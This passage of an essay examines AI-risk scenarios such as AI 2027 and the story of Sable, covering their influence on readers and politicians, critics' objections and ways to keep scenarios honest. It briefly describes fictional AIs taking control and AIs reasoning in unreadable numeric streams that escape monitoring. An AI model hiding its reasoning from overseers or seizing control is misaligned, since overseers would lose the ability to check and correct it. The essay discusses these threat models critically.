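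This is more candid about what Yudkowsky and Soares invented than a precise date would be. But the chess comparison assumes a player who is trying to win, and the main dispute is whether an AI would want anything that conflicts with human survival. The story of Sable shows what would follow if it did, so the argument that it would has to come from the rest of the book. And since the story has no dates or milestones, nobody can score it as the *AI 2027* team has scored its own. When Soares presented the book at Harvard, the audience became somewhat more worried on average, but nobody can tell how much of the change came from the story and how much from the arguments.

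### Reach and influence

About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and video versions have had millions of views. The attention surprised Lifland. His impression is that people who entered AI safety because of the scenario understand the danger more clearly than those who came by other routes. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read the scenario, so its effect on their concern is unknown.

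Its most powerful known reader is Vice-President JD Vance. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance on his podcast in May 2025, shortly after interviewing Kokotajlo there. Vance said he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", without naming it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause too. He evidently knew about the danger, but nothing in his answer suggests that the story changed his mind, since he could have said the same without reading it.

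Kokotajlo had feared something like this. He told Sun that companies would probably quote the scenario to raise money and cite China as a reason to cut corners on safety. He thought they would find such reasons anyway, and compared keeping quiet to not mentioning a cliff in case the bus driver accelerates. The worry still keeps him up at night "a bit". According to the AI Futures Project, he testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. So some lawmakers are listening to him, though his years at OpenAI may have contributed as much to the invitation as the scenario did.

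Two scenarios from 2026 seem to have had quicker effects. In February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a report from June 2028 on how AI agents replaced so many office workers that unemployment passed 10%, people stopped spending and share prices collapsed. It concerns an economic crisis, not catastrophic AI risk. On the first trading day after publication, shares fell in several of the companies it mentioned, including delivery and payment firms, and financial journalists linked the falls to the scenario.

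Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* says that the story "caused stocks to dip". It may have, but investors had been nervous about AI's effect on software companies for weeks, and they also faced news of American tariffs that Monday. Even if the story caused the entire fall, the sellers need not have believed it, because a trader who thinks a story is nonsense will still sell if others seem likely to take it seriously.

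The third scenario Gizmodo discusses, "Europe 2031", is the work of eight people from AI research, think tanks and investment. Its heroine, Caroline, tries to persuade Europe to take AI seriously and fails. By the end, Europe has no defence against hackers using AI, its economy is failing, and the United States and China control the technology. Caroline has left her job and depends on a billionaire friend for money. (Her mother has also died.)

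Gizmodo, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the story fed a "feverish discussion" of whether Europe should have its own technology, that members of the European Parliament had read it, and that it informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. This is better evidence of influence than a visitor count because it concerns what people in politics were discussing. But European politicians had already been arguing about dependence on American technology for years, so showing that the story mattered would require identifying a vote, a budget or a clause that it changed. Its readers also concluded that Europe should build more AI of its own, which is close to the opposite of what people worried about an AI race would want.

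### The critics

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, and Jessica Dai discuss their objections to *AI 2027*. Huang found the story too smooth to argue with, because readers can hardly tell which claims matter most or which research supports each one. She also objected that its authors fix one trajectory in readers' minds and then excuse themselves by saying that the uncertainty is very wide. If it is that wide, she asked, why not draw a completely different trajectory?

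Dai recalled school debating competitions where one team would argue step by step that passing a law would lead to human extinction, and the other would argue that not passing it would. Both teams had research to support every step. The example illustrates why evidence for each step is not enough, though it does not show that any particular step in *AI 2027* is weak.

They were also troubled by how little the people in the story do. Huang compared the story to a train moving forward, and thought it bleak that the fate of humanity comes down to a committee voting 6–4 one way or the other. A friend of hers who works on AI safety found the story depressing. This is a serious drawback if the point is to get people to act. Audiences of climate and nuclear films also often came away concerned but unsure what they could do.

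The linguist Emily Bender makes a harsher objection in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025). She argues that *AI 2027* works like fan fiction, whose writers can skip much of the explanation because readers already know and love someone else's invented world. In this case, she says, the world comes from Bostrom and others who expect superintelligence. She objects to the scenario being passed off as original and as non-fiction, not to fan fiction itself, and calls the result "dishonest or disguised fan fiction".

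She is right that the plot will seem much more natural to people who already expect AI to improve itself rapidly. But the authors call it a scenario, publish their reasons and invite rival scenarios, so calling it "dishonest" is unfair. The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. An outsider can still check whether AI writes most of a company's code, and by 2026 the authors' predictions on such points had held up rather well.

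The Gizmodo writer, who once published a book of imagined disasters, complains that writers of such stories start from an apocalypse and work backwards. *AI 2027* describes the opposite method, which starts from the present and asks what would happen next. But Kokotajlo had already put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, so he was likely to reach a catastrophe that way too. The Gizmodo writer told his own readers not to base decisions on his stories. They told him he had scared them and asked him for advice.

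### What a scenario can expose

Kokotajlo and his colleagues reply that an abstract claim hides more assumptions than a story does. It is easy to write that AI will help make AI safe. To put this in a story, the authors had to decide who checks the work, how long it takes and what rival companies do in the meantime. Huang noticed that OpenBrain's safety researchers hand their work to AIs with too little supervision, and asked why people who are terrified of such AIs would do that. She could ask this only because the authors had written the scene. Individual assumptions can be easier to see in a story, even if a smooth plot makes the whole hard to check.

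Writing a scenario can also show authors what they are assuming. Lifland says the team spent some time trying to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics believable. They took this as evidence about the world, but it may partly reflect their own assumptions, since Huang suspects that they underrate cooperation between countries. In July 2026 they tried again with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In it, the United States and China make their AI research very open to each other, so that neither feels it has to race. Lawfare reports that the team calls its method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work.

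Alexander also hopes the story will help people recognise a warning sign. In the race ending, OpenBrain lets its AIs reason and communicate in streams of numbers that people cannot read, which makes the AIs more capable but impossible to monitor. He would like real researchers facing that choice to remember that it doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. A researcher who rejected the method for that reason alone would be generalising from fictional evidence. But if the memory only prompted the researcher to ask whether anyone could still check what the AIs are planning, the story would be useful without serving as evidence.

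People who disagree can also compare rival scenarios to find where their predictions diverge. Kokotajlo has seen this work at small workshops, where each participant had three hours to write a scenario. The organisers taped the scenarios to a wall, from the slowest future to the fastest, and people discussed the differences. Two people may find that they agree about the next three years and differ only on whether AI then starts to improve itself quickly. That is much easier to discuss than whether one of them is a "doomer".

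So far this has worked better in workshops than in public. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for alternative scenarios but received only about 15, most of them poor. Kokotajlo particularly wanted optimists to explain in similar detail how things go well, and complained that Dario Amodei's hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* has no dates and assumes that somebody makes AI safe. Until more people write good alternatives, readers will compare *AI 2027* mostly with the films they remember.

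### Keeping a scenario honest

A writer could start by giving probabilities for the main steps and for the outcome by any route. Readers need both. Without probabilities for the steps, they will overrate the particular story, and if they see only a list of small numbers, they may underrate the danger, as participants did in Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments. Lifland's 10–20% for the AI's goals, for example, belongs beside the scene it describes, where readers who skip the supplements would see it.

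More branches would also help. *AI 2027* has only two endings, which share everything up to late 2027, so a reader who doubts the first half has no alternative to read. Dai suggested letting readers choose at many points, so they could see which decisions matter and who makes them. This would also partly answer Huang's complaint about the train. But each branch takes months to research, and a story with fifty would lose the momentum that makes people finish it.

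Writers can also mark what they invented. Kokotajlo told Sun that the authors made Vance the winner of the 2028 election because they had to choose someone, and that readers should not make much of it. Labels could separate guesses like this from claims the authors would defend, and the viewers in Norwich who could not tell science from Hollywood would probably have welcomed them. Labels might not be enough, since Gizmodo's writer plainly warned his readers and they still treated his stories as predictions. Researchers could easily test whether labels inside the story work better than one at the front.

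Finally, someone should score the predictions, preferably someone other than the authors. Dai worried that if an event failed to happen on time, forecasters would say that the general trend was still right. The best protection is to write down in advance what would count as a miss. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outsider, scores Aschenbrenner's forecast *Situational Awareness* and does not count some claims as successes despite favourable headlines. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, also independent of the forecast it scores, gives each prediction its own page, with evidence for and against and a note of what would change the verdict. For now, the only fair verdict on the scenes in which AI takes control is one of the tracker's options, "Not Yet Testable".
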